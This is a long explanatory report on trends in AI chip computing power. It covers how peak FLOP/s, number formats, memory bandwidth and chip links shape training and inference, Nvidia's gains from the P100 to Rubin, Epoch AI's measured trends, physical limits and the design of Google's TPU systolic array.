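# Trends in AI computing power: faster single chips and the spread of custom and varied hardware

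## How a chip's computing power is measured

AI chips are processors specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies use them to build and run AI models, so the number and speed of the chips a company can get largely determine how big its models are and how many people can use them. Each new chip does far more arithmetic than the last, and the work is spreading from general-purpose graphics processors to a wider range of chips, including many that large technology companies design for themselves.

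In its *人工智能白皮书* (*Artificial Intelligence White Paper*) of April 2022, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese think tank, described "single-point" computing power as still rising, and customised and diversified computing power as an important direction of development. It attributed the pace of chip development to demand, since the computation that models needed had grown far faster than the hardware and the use of finished models was spreading everywhere. Both trends are harder to measure than they sound, because "computing power", "one chip" and "diversified" each have more than one meaning.

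### Operations per second

The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is how many of these a chip can do each second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak of about 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits (zeros or ones) represent each number. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and sixteen bits 65,536, so shorter formats are coarser, but they take up less memory and need less circuitry. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. At 16 bits, the H100's peak is therefore about 990 trillion operations per second. A speed is close to meaningless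 without its number format, since a manufacturer can double the headline figure by quoting a format with half the bits. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring parameters in a model are zero, which doubles their rated speed again. In this sparse mode, the H100's 8-bit rating rises to about 3,958 trillion operations per second. Few models have zeros in this pattern, so analysts generally compare chips by their dense ratings, which assume no multiplications are skipped.

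All of these figures, dense or sparse, are peaks that assume every arithmetic unit on the chip is busy on every clock cycle. In practice, the units spend much of their time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a task achieves is called utilisation. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) opens with the example of a company that serves a 70-billion-parameter model on a box of H100s at 15% utilisation and 70 tokens per second for each user. (A token is the unit of text a language model handles, typically a short word or part of one.) The FLOP/s figure alone is not enough to judge whether that is good, because performance also depends on memory.

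### Dies, packages and racks

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon, typically 300 mm across, and cut each disc into rectangles called dies. A package joins one or more dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits right beside the processor. A rack is a cabinet that holds many linked packages, along with the ordinary processors, network switches and cooling they need.

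The word "chip" is clear enough for the H100, which has one large processor die in its package, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has two dies in each package. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses the small print on his slide to show that he was counting dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million GPUs in the usual sense of packages. By Huang's count, Nvidia's NVL72 rack, named for its 72 packages, holds 144 GPUs. Nvidia also sells a "superchip" that combines two Blackwell packages with a conventional processor.

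Part of any increase in performance "per chip" may come from more silicon in the package. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by marking whether each peak figure belongs to a chip, a card or a complete system. Epoch AI counts packages, which is the more common convention.

### Training, inference and a worked example

Training runs huge amounts of text or other data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. In a standard language model, inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes roughly three times as many because the computer must also calculate how to adjust each parameter.

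More importantly, training and inference differ in how many tokens a chip can process at once. During training the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together. During inference a model generates one token at a time, because each depends on the one before, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for every new token. Inference therefore depends on the memory's capacity, which is how many bytes it holds, and its bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second the processor can read from it.

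A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 70 GB, which just fits in the H100's 80 GB of memory. The H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second. Each token takes one pass, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token is 140 billion operations, and the chip can do 1,979 trillion per second, enough for about 14,000 tokens. With a single user, more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is therefore idle.

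Erdil writes the time per token as the larger of two times:

time per token = max( *pN* / *B* , 2*Nb* / *C* )

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the operations per second and *b* the number of users the chip serves at once. The first term is the time to read the parameters and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. Only the second depends on *b*, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for every waiting user. Extra users therefore don't slow the chip until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The two times are equal when *b* = *pC* / 2*B*, which for this example is about 295 users.

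| Users served at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 48 | 2,400 | 17% |
| 295 | 48 | 14,100 | about 100% |
| 590 | 24 | 14,100 | 100% |

These figures are upper limits, because the formula leaves out the data a model stores for each conversation, which takes up memory and which the chip must also read. With 70 GB of parameters on an 80 GB chip, 295 users would have about 34 MB each, enough for only short exchanges. Memory capacity would probably limit the number of users well before arithmetic did. The general lesson still holds, and it explains why inference benchmarks tend to report two speeds, tokens per second for each user and tokens per second for each chip. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes one such benchmark and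 notes that a chip's total output is highest when it serves many clients at once.

When a chip processes a user's prompt, all the tokens are known in advance, so it can handle them together, much as in training, and arithmetic usually limits its speed. Operators can exploit this difference between processing prompts and generating tokens. In September 2025 Nvidia described a system that uses one set of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate tokens. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this raises utilisation significantly without changing the chips' peak FLOP/s.

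### Links between chips

An operator who wants faster replies can split the model across several chips, so that each reads only its own share of the parameters. The chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, which takes time. To account for this, Erdil adds a term that grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips.

Erdil's formula gives the fastest replies from the 70-billion-parameter model at about 16 H100s, which produce about 310 tokens per second for each user, roughly six times the speed of one chip. This assumes 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and about a microsecond for each hop between neighbouring chips. At 64 chips the speed falls to about 210 tokens per second, because communication takes longer than reading the memory. Erdil acknowledges that the formula is crude, but the maximum he calculated for Llama 3 70B, Meta's model of this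 size, is within a factor of two of the roughly 150 tokens per second that the fastest provider using Nvidia chips achieved in 2024.

Links between chips also matter for training, where thousands of chips must stay synchronized. Nvidia and Google each developed their own links for this (NVLink and ICI). A chip's useful speed thus depends on at least its arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed. These have improved at different rates. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that memory grew more slowly than arithmetic speed, a gap that engineers call the memory wall.

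### GPUs and custom chips

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a programmable parallel processor that engineers first developed to draw images. It suits AI because most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which repeats the same few operations over large grids of numbers. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) traces how Nvidia has added AI-specific hardware to successive generations of its data-centre GPUs since 2017, beginning with units that multiply small blocks of numbers, while removing many of the parts that only graphics needs.

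Designers build a custom chip, which the industry often calls an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), for one company's needs or one class of calculation, and leave out most of what these do not require. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the main examples. The case for specialising strengthened as general-purpose processors stopped improving quickly. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a 2018 lecture in which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson made this argument. They said the speed of a conventional processor on a single task had grown 52% a year in the 1980s and was by then growing about 3% a year.

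Companies also design their own chips to save money. You et al. cite an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. An H100 sold for more than $20,000, and the Trainium2 has about 66% of its peak speed and a similar amount of memory, so Amazon pays less than a third as much for the same peak arithmetic. Much of that difference is probably Nvidia's profit margin rather than a better design, since You et al. estimate that Nvidia's newer B200 costs only about $6,400 to make, while Huang quoted its price as $30,000 to $40,000. A company that designs its own chips avoids most of that markup, but has to pay for the design work and write much of the software itself.

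Whether a chip is custom is also separate from whether it is for sale. A merchant chip is one that any buyer can get, such as Nvidia's or AMD's GPUs. Some merchant chips have very unusual designs, and Google has begun to sell TPUs, which it designed for its own use, to outside companies.

### The H100-equivalent

Adding up the computing power of the world's chips requires a common unit, and the most widely used is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, and a TPU v3, from 2018, as about 0.06.

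Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that the major AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. It argues that choosing a different number of bits would seldom change the ratios between chips much, since peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits. US export rules use a related score, total processing performance, which multiplies peak speed by the number of bits.

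Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy that rests on paper specifications. Some of those specifications are guesses. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it is about double the 16-bit one. A more serious problem is that the unit leaves out everything except peak arithmetic, including memory speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. But it reads its memory at about 4.8 TB/s, which in the example above would give a single user about 69 tokens per second instead of the H100's 48.

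This can distort trends as well as comparisons. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent seems to have missed much of the recent progress in inference, though it is likely a better guide for training, where arithmetic is more often the limit.

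### Three meanings of diversification

The second trend, diversification, can mean more suppliers, more designs or more countries, which do not always go together. CAICT's examples in 2022 mixed these meanings. They included Chinese start-ups making GPUs, which added suppliers and a country but no new kind of design, as well as specialised chips from Cambricon and Baidu and more experimental ideas such as brain-inspired processors.

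AMD's data-centre GPUs give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but they are also American and broadly the same type of chip. Groq, an American start-up, brought a different design to market, but Nvidia then absorbed much of the company in a $20 billion deal. The deal added to Nvidia's range of designs and left the market with one fewer independent supplier.

Simple counts can exaggerate all three. The survey by Reuther and colleagues lists accelerators from at least ten countries and sorts them into six kinds of technology, but many are small chips for cameras, cars or sensors. A product with negligible sales gets one entry, the same as the H100. Epoch AI tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) because they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Four of the five are American, and all four depend on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

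## How a single Nvidia chip became faster

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are a natural way to track chip speed because the company has released a new generation every one to three years and analysts already compare other makers' chips with the H100. The peak speed that Nvidia quotes for its newest chip rose about 2,400-fold between the P100 of 2016 and Rubin, which began shipping in 2026. Measured with 16-bit numbers throughout and no skipped multiplications, it rose about 190-fold.

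| Chip | Year | Headline peak (trillion operations per second) | Format behind the headline | Dense 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 16-bit | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit, matrix units | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 8-bit, sparse | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 3,958 | 8-bit, sparse | 990 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 2,500 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 50,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 4,000 |

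Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, charted the older headline figures in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) and added the B200 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). The 16-bit figures for the A100 and B200 are the headline figures halved once for sparsity and once for each doubling of the number of bits. The largest jump in the right-hand column, almost sixfold in a year, came when the V100 introduced units that multiply whole matrices.

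The last three generations also differ in how much silicon and memory a package holds.

| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billion) | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Processor dies per package | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense 16-bit peak (trillion/s) | 990 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Dense 8-bit peak (trillion/s) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Dense 4-bit peak (trillion/s) | none | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 192 | 288 |
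| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |

Power has also risen. Epoch AI's chip sales data lists 400 W for an A100 and 700 W for an H100. Nvidia's public table for Rubin has no power figure, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports 2,300 W, after a late increase of about 500 W. Nvidia has not confirmed either number.

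### Rubin as it ships

Nvidia's main Rubin product is a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors. When Nvidia published its results on 17 November 2026, it said that the racks were shipping and that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and others were already running them, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter.

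The shipping chip has slightly less bandwidth than Nvidia announced. In a technical description updated in March 2026, Nvidia promised up to 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s for the links between GPUs, and it repeated both figures in July. By late November, its specification table listed 19.2 TB/s and 3 TB/s. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis had expected the memory to fall short, with early shipments nearer 20 TB/s. Nvidia wanted to catch up with AMD's MI450, so it asked memory makers for speeds well above the official standard for HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and the makers had trouble reaching them.

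Nvidia's current table lists the headline speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second as a sparse figure, and the dense figure is 35,000. On earlier chips the sparse figure was twice the dense one, but here it is only about 1.4 times as high. Nvidia attributes the higher figure to a new "adaptive compression" in the hardware.

Rubin Ultra comes next, and Nvidia originally planned it for the second half of 2027 with four processor dies, 1 TB of memory and 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That plan now looks doubtful. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* mentions unofficial reports that Nvidia cancelled a four-die package because of technical problems. According to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, Nvidia insisted in July 2026 that its roadmap was intact, but Huang did not address rumours that the next rack design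 had slipped from 2027 to 2028.

### Dally's breakdown

Dally has tried to explain the speedup, starting from the K20X of 2012, which did about 4 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers. Ten years later the H100 reached about 4,000 trillion, a thousandfold gain, and the B200 raised the gain to roughly 5,000-fold.

| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
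| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Second die | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

**Shorter number formats** contributed most to the speedup. A circuit multiplies two binary numbers the way people do long multiplication on paper, by combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adding up the results. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 16-bit one takes 1.1.

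Four-bit numbers are less accurate because four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, recovers some of the lost accuracy by giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so that the 16 values cover only the range the group needs. Designers also choose where to cut off extreme values so that a few outliers don't stretch the scale. In his talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said the two techniques together add nearly two bits of accuracy, making the format about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit one.

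**Matrix instructions** save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5, so about 95% of the energy goes to preparation. The V100's matrix instruction multiplies two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and adds the result to a third. Its 64 multiplications and 64 additions use 110 picojoules in total, while preparation still uses about 30. The energy per operation drops from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold saving that is close to Dally's factor of 12.5. Nvidia calls the units that run these instructions Tensor Cores.

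Dally attributes little of the speedup to better manufacturing. Between the K20X and the B200, the name of the manufacturing process went from 28 nanometres to 4, which suggests a sevenfold shrink. Dally argues that these names no longer match any physical length. He considers the spacing of the metal wires a better measure, and says it shrank slightly less than threefold.

His factor of 3 probably understates the contribution of better manufacturing, because he measures the process by performance per watt alone. Smaller transistors also let designers fit more transistors, and so more arithmetic units, on a die. Transistor counts on AI chips doubled about every 2.9 years in Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study, which comes to 18-fold over twelve years. Designers needed those transistors to build the extra units that the shorter formats made practical.

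**Sparsity** is the weakest item on the list, because few models have parameters with the required zeros. Rubin can also apply the two-in-four pattern to the scores a language model computes for how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. It can keep the two larger scores in each group of four as it produces them, then skip the rest in later steps. This doesn't require retraining the model to have zeros in the right places, so it may see more use than the older form of sparsity.

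**The second die** came with Blackwell. Dally admitted in the Singapore talk that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two dies as one GPU. Both dies are full-sized, and the 10 TB/s link between them is fast enough for software to treat them as a single processor. The buyer does get twice the computing power per GPU, but it takes twice as much silicon.

Dally's list omits the increase in power use, although his own figures imply it. He put the gain in energy efficiency over the twelve years at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the B200 must use about four times as much power as the K20X. The second die accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of two must be included in the other factors on his list, which multiply to 2,400 although efficiency rose only 1,250-fold, so the breakdown is best read as a rough ranking.

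### What remains at a fixed number format

Rubin comes about four years after the H100, and its gain over the older chip depends heavily on what is held constant. The table divides Rubin's figures by the H100's. The first column compares the headline figures with sparsity, which are 4-bit for Rubin and 8-bit for the H100. The two power rows use Rubin's reported 1,800 W and 2,300 W.

| Rubin relative to H100 | Headline | Dense 8-bit | Dense 16-bit |
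|---|---|---|---|
| Per package | 12.6× | 8.8× | 4.0× |
| Per die | 6.3× | 4.4× | 2.0× |
| Per transistor | 3.0× | 2.1× | 1.0× |
| Per watt, at 1,800 W | 4.9× | 3.4× | 1.6× |
| Per watt, at 2,300 W | 3.8× | 2.7× | 1.2× |

Speed per transistor at 16 bits has not changed since 2022. The H100, Blackwell and Rubin all perform about 12 trillion operations per second for every billion transistors, so all of the growth in 16-bit speed came from putting more transistors in the package. With 32-bit numbers outside the matrix units, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, Blackwell 80 trillion and Rubin 130 trillion. Rubin has two dies, so each one is marginally slower than an H100 die.

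The designers still contributed by putting the new transistors where AI developers wanted them. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean engineering commentary, attributes Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell in dense 4-bit arithmetic to 40% more processor cores (224, up from 160), matrix units twice as wide, and a 25% faster clock. These factors multiply to exactly 3.5. The gain at 16 bits is only 1.6-fold, less than the extra cores and faster clock alone would give, so the wider units evidently don't speed up 16-bit arithmetic.

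Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Rubin is 4.4 times faster at 8 bits than at 16. A Rubin package therefore counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents by the usual 8-bit measure but 4 by a 16-bit one. The higher figure is right for a developer who trains and serves models in 8-bit formats, while a developer who still needs 16 bits for part of the work should expect a figure between 4 and 8.8.

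The per-watt rows are the least certain because the power figures are unconfirmed and operators seldom run chips at their limit. Nvidia says a 100 MW data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which allows 2,500 W for each, including its share of processors, networking and cooling. An eight-GPU H100 server draws 11.3 kW by Dally's figures, or about 1,400 W per GPU, excluding cooling for the building. By these figures, Rubin's 16-bit speed per watt is about 2.3 times the H100's. This comparison favours Rubin, since chips sharing a capped power supply may not reach their rated peak.

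Peak figures also leave out gains from software. Dally's 2023 talk included results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train a set of models. In two and a half years, better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster. The H100 was up to 6.7 times faster than the A100 had been at the start, though its 16-bit peak is only 3.2 times as high. Some of the apparent progress between generations therefore comes from software improvements that also sped up the older chip.

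Nvidia projects that Rubin will generate ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell for one particular model, and that training will need a quarter as many GPUs. Higher peak arithmetic speed can't explain a tenfold gain, so most of it would have to come from memory, links, 4-bit arithmetic and software. Nvidia chose the workloads and says the figures may change.

### The measured trends

Epoch AI's 2023 study is the most careful measurement of the trend across many chips. It covered 47 accelerators that researchers had used in notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023, along with 1,948 other GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The study took peak performance figures from manufacturers' specification sheets and fitted exponential trends to them. To get a range for each trend, it repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamplings of the data.

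| Quantity (AI accelerators) | Doubling time | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations per second | 2.3 years | 2.1–2.6 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.9 |
| 32-bit speed per watt | 3.0 years | 2.7–3.3 |
| Transistors | 2.9 years | 2.5–3.3 |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 3–6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years | 3–5 |

The study kept the number format fixed and counted the gain from matrix units separately. On the average chip, 16-bit matrix arithmetic ran about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit matrix arithmetic ran about 13 times as fast. On the H100, the ratios were 15 and 30.

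In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) repeated the exercise for 16-bit arithmetic, using a larger Epoch AI database that now covers more than 170 accelerators. Performance rose 36% a year, which again means doubling every 2.3 years. But Epoch AI gave only about 20% a year for raw speed when it announced the database. Both figures are supposed to exclude the extra gains from matrix units and shorter formats, so they should be closer. The lower figure looks like the outlier, since separate studies of different samples have found doubling times near 2.3 years.

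At the steady trend of 36% a year, a chip becomes about 22 times faster in a decade. Dally found a factor of 1,000 over about the same period. Shorter number formats, matrix units and sparsity account for the remaining factor of roughly 46.

The same difference explains the argument over "Huang's law". In a 2018 keynote quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, against tenfold for Moore's law. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors in a given area doubles about every two years, which by itself would give less than sixfold in five years.) In an earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI tested the 25-fold pace as a general trend and judged it strongly overstated. Raw 32-bit speed in that sample had doubled every 2.3 years, while Huang's figure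 implies doubling every 1.1 years.

Huang's law still describes Nvidia's headline figures, which rose 12.6-fold over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, close to the 13-fold gain expected at Huang's pace. That increase required again halving the bits used for each number and adding a second die. At a fixed 16 bits, the gain was 4-fold, or about 42% a year, a little above Rahman's trend.

#### Price and energy

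Speed per dollar has grown at much the same rate as speed. In the study of 470 GPUs, it doubled every 2.5 years, and every 2.1 years for the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used. Epoch AI preferred the 2.5-year figure because it suspected that the 2.1-year figure partly reflected researchers buying better GPUs over time. In its later database, speed per dollar for leading AI chips improved by 30% a year, doubling in about 2.6 years.

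Buyers are paying much more for each recent Nvidia chip but getting more computation per dollar. In Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 costs $12,000 and an H100 costs $25,000. The H100 is three times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic for about twice the price, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation. The B200 raised that another 1.8-fold, assuming a price in the middle of the $30,000 to $40,000 range that Huang quoted. Across both steps, computation per dollar grew about 29% a year between 2020 and 2024.

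Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. If it had followed the trend of doubling every three years, Rubin would be about 2.5 times as efficient as the H100. At the reported chip power, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers it is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient, which is ahead of the trend. Most of the recent improvement in efficiency has therefore come from less precise arithmetic.

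Memory has improved faster than the trend in the 2023 study. Bandwidth rose 5.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin, doubling every 1.6 years instead of every four, and capacity rose 3.6-fold. The 70-billion-parameter model that generates at most 48 tokens per second for a single user on an H100 could reach about 274 on Rubin. But 8-bit arithmetic speed rose even more, so the memory wall, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, has widened somewhat. In the same example, keeping the arithmetic units busy takes about 295 simultaneous users on an H100 and about 456 on Rubin.

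### What the faster chip means for training

According to Dally's chart, the computation used in a leading training run grew about 10-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. If each GPU became 5,000 times faster, the remaining factor of 2,000 had to come from using many GPUs at once.

The 5,000-fold figure overstates the chip's contribution because it includes 4-bit arithmetic and sparsity, which contributed little to training runs before 2024. The B200's dense 16-bit speed is about 630 times the K20X's 32-bit speed, so more chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of roughly 16,000. Single chips improved faster than any other component in the machine, but their speed explains the smaller part of the increase in training compute.

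### Physical limits

Lithography machines print a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask, and the largest area they can expose at once is 858 square millimetres. Rubin's dies are already about 800 square millimetres. Using more silicon means joining several dies, which requires very fast links and precise packaging. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect, so a smaller share of them works.

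In 2023 Epoch AI observed that die sizes had stopped growing at the print limit, and suggested that the industry might not have found a way past it. Blackwell avoided the limit the following year by putting two dies in one package. From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors per package doubled about every 1.9 years, fast enough to keep up with Moore's law, while the number per die doubled only every 3.7 years. Going from one die to two can double the count only once, and the reported cancellation of the four-die package suggests that the next doubling will be harder.

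Heat is a more immediate limit. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so 2,300 W spread over two dies of 800 square millimetres each is about 1.4 W per square millimetre, minus the share used by the memory stacks. The 72 GPUs in a rack would give off about 166 kW. Nvidia removes this heat with liquid that enters the rack at 45°C, which is warm enough for outside air to cool the liquid in many climates.

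The heat comes from switching. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a tiny amount of electrical capacity, and loses energy of about

*E* = ½ *C V*²

where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires reduce *C*. Lowering *V* helps more, because the voltage enters as a square, and for decades manufacturers lowered it with each generation. They can no longer do so by much, because at low voltages a transistor switches slowly and leaks current when it should be off.

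An experimental Nvidia chip in Dally's slides shows the trade-off. It can run at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. By the formula, each switch uses about a fifth as much energy at the lowest voltage as at the highest, but the clock falls nearly twelvefold, from 1,760 to 152 MHz. Operators of large data centres can make a milder version of this trade-off. Nvidia says that running Rubin GPUs at more efficient settings lets an operator fit up to 40% more of them into the same power budget, with minimal loss of performance on each.

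Moving data takes even more energy than arithmetic. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) put the energy of reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. The figures describe an older manufacturing process, but Patel and Singh argue that the gap has not closed as transistors have shrunk. More efficient arithmetic therefore saves a falling share of the total energy, and designers increasingly try to keep data close to where the chip uses it.

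Warnings about these limits have a mixed record. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI expected memory to remain a bottleneck unless it improved faster, which it then did. Epoch AI also wrote that energy was not yet a realistic obstacle to scaling but might become one. The power each chip draws has since roughly tripled, and Nvidia now describes its products in terms of what fits into 100 MW. The limits were real, but engineers have so far got round them by using more silicon, power and money for each package.

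Some of these ways to make chips faster are running out. Number formats can hardly get shorter than 4 bits. In the Singapore talk, Dally put the overhead of fetching and decoding instructions at about 11%, so removing all of it would make a chip only about a ninth faster. Shorter number formats and lower instruction overhead together account for a factor of 400 in his breakdown of the 5,000-fold gain.

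In 2024 Dally expected another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, better number formats and less movement of data. One of his ideas is to store logarithms instead of ordinary floating-point numbers. In a 4-bit example, this lowers the worst rounding error from 13% to 9%. It also turns multiplication into simple addition, but makes adding two numbers harder. The experimental chip did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second for each watt, about six times Rubin's dense rating at 2,300 W. It reached this efficiency at its lowest voltage, with half of the inputs set to zero, on a die of 0.153 square millimetres. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a full-sized chip with its own memory and links.

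## Google's TPU, a chip designed for one kind of calculation

Nvidia made its GPUs better at AI by adding matrix units to a processor that could already do many other things. Google started from the other end. Its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which went into Google's data centres in 2015, was a matrix multiplier with little else on the die. (A tensor is a grid of numbers, and a matrix is the two-dimensional kind.)

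Google had discussed special hardware as early as 2006, but the few programs that could have used it ran almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognise speech would force it to double its data centres. Doing that with conventional processors would have been very expensive, so Google started an urgent project to build a custom chip for inference and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The target for the new chip was ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU.

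The team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, and kept it simple to save time. The TPU sits on a card in an ordinary server, which sends it instructions from a set of only about a dozen. Control circuits take up 2% of the die, while arithmetic units and the memory that feeds them take up about two-thirds.

### The systolic array

The first TPU's multipliers form a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns. On every clock cycle, each of the 65,536 cells can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running total. At 700 million cycles a second and two operations per cell, that comes to 92 trillion operations per second.

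Engineers call such a grid a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by a heart. A small example is the product of two 2-by-2 matrices. Suppose the inputs have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights (the model's parameters) have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each result combines a row of inputs with a column of weights, so the first result is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

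The array first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each step, while running totals move one cell down. The top row receives 1 and then 3. The bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one step later so that each input arrives together with the total from the cell above.

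| Step | Cell with 5 | Cell with 6 | Cell with 7 | Cell with 8 | Finished results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 2 × 7 + 5 = 19 | – | 19 |
| 3 | – | 3 × 6 = 18 | 4 × 7 + 15 = 43 | 2 × 8 + 6 = 22 | 43, 22 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 4 × 8 + 18 = 50 | 50 |

The calculation takes eight multiplications. A processor that fetched both numbers from memory for each multiplication would make 16 reads, and it might also have to store four intermediate products and fetch them again. The array makes eight reads, one for each input and each weight. For example, it reads the 1 once, then multiplies it by the 5 and by the 6. The intermediate products go directly to the cell below without being stored in memory.

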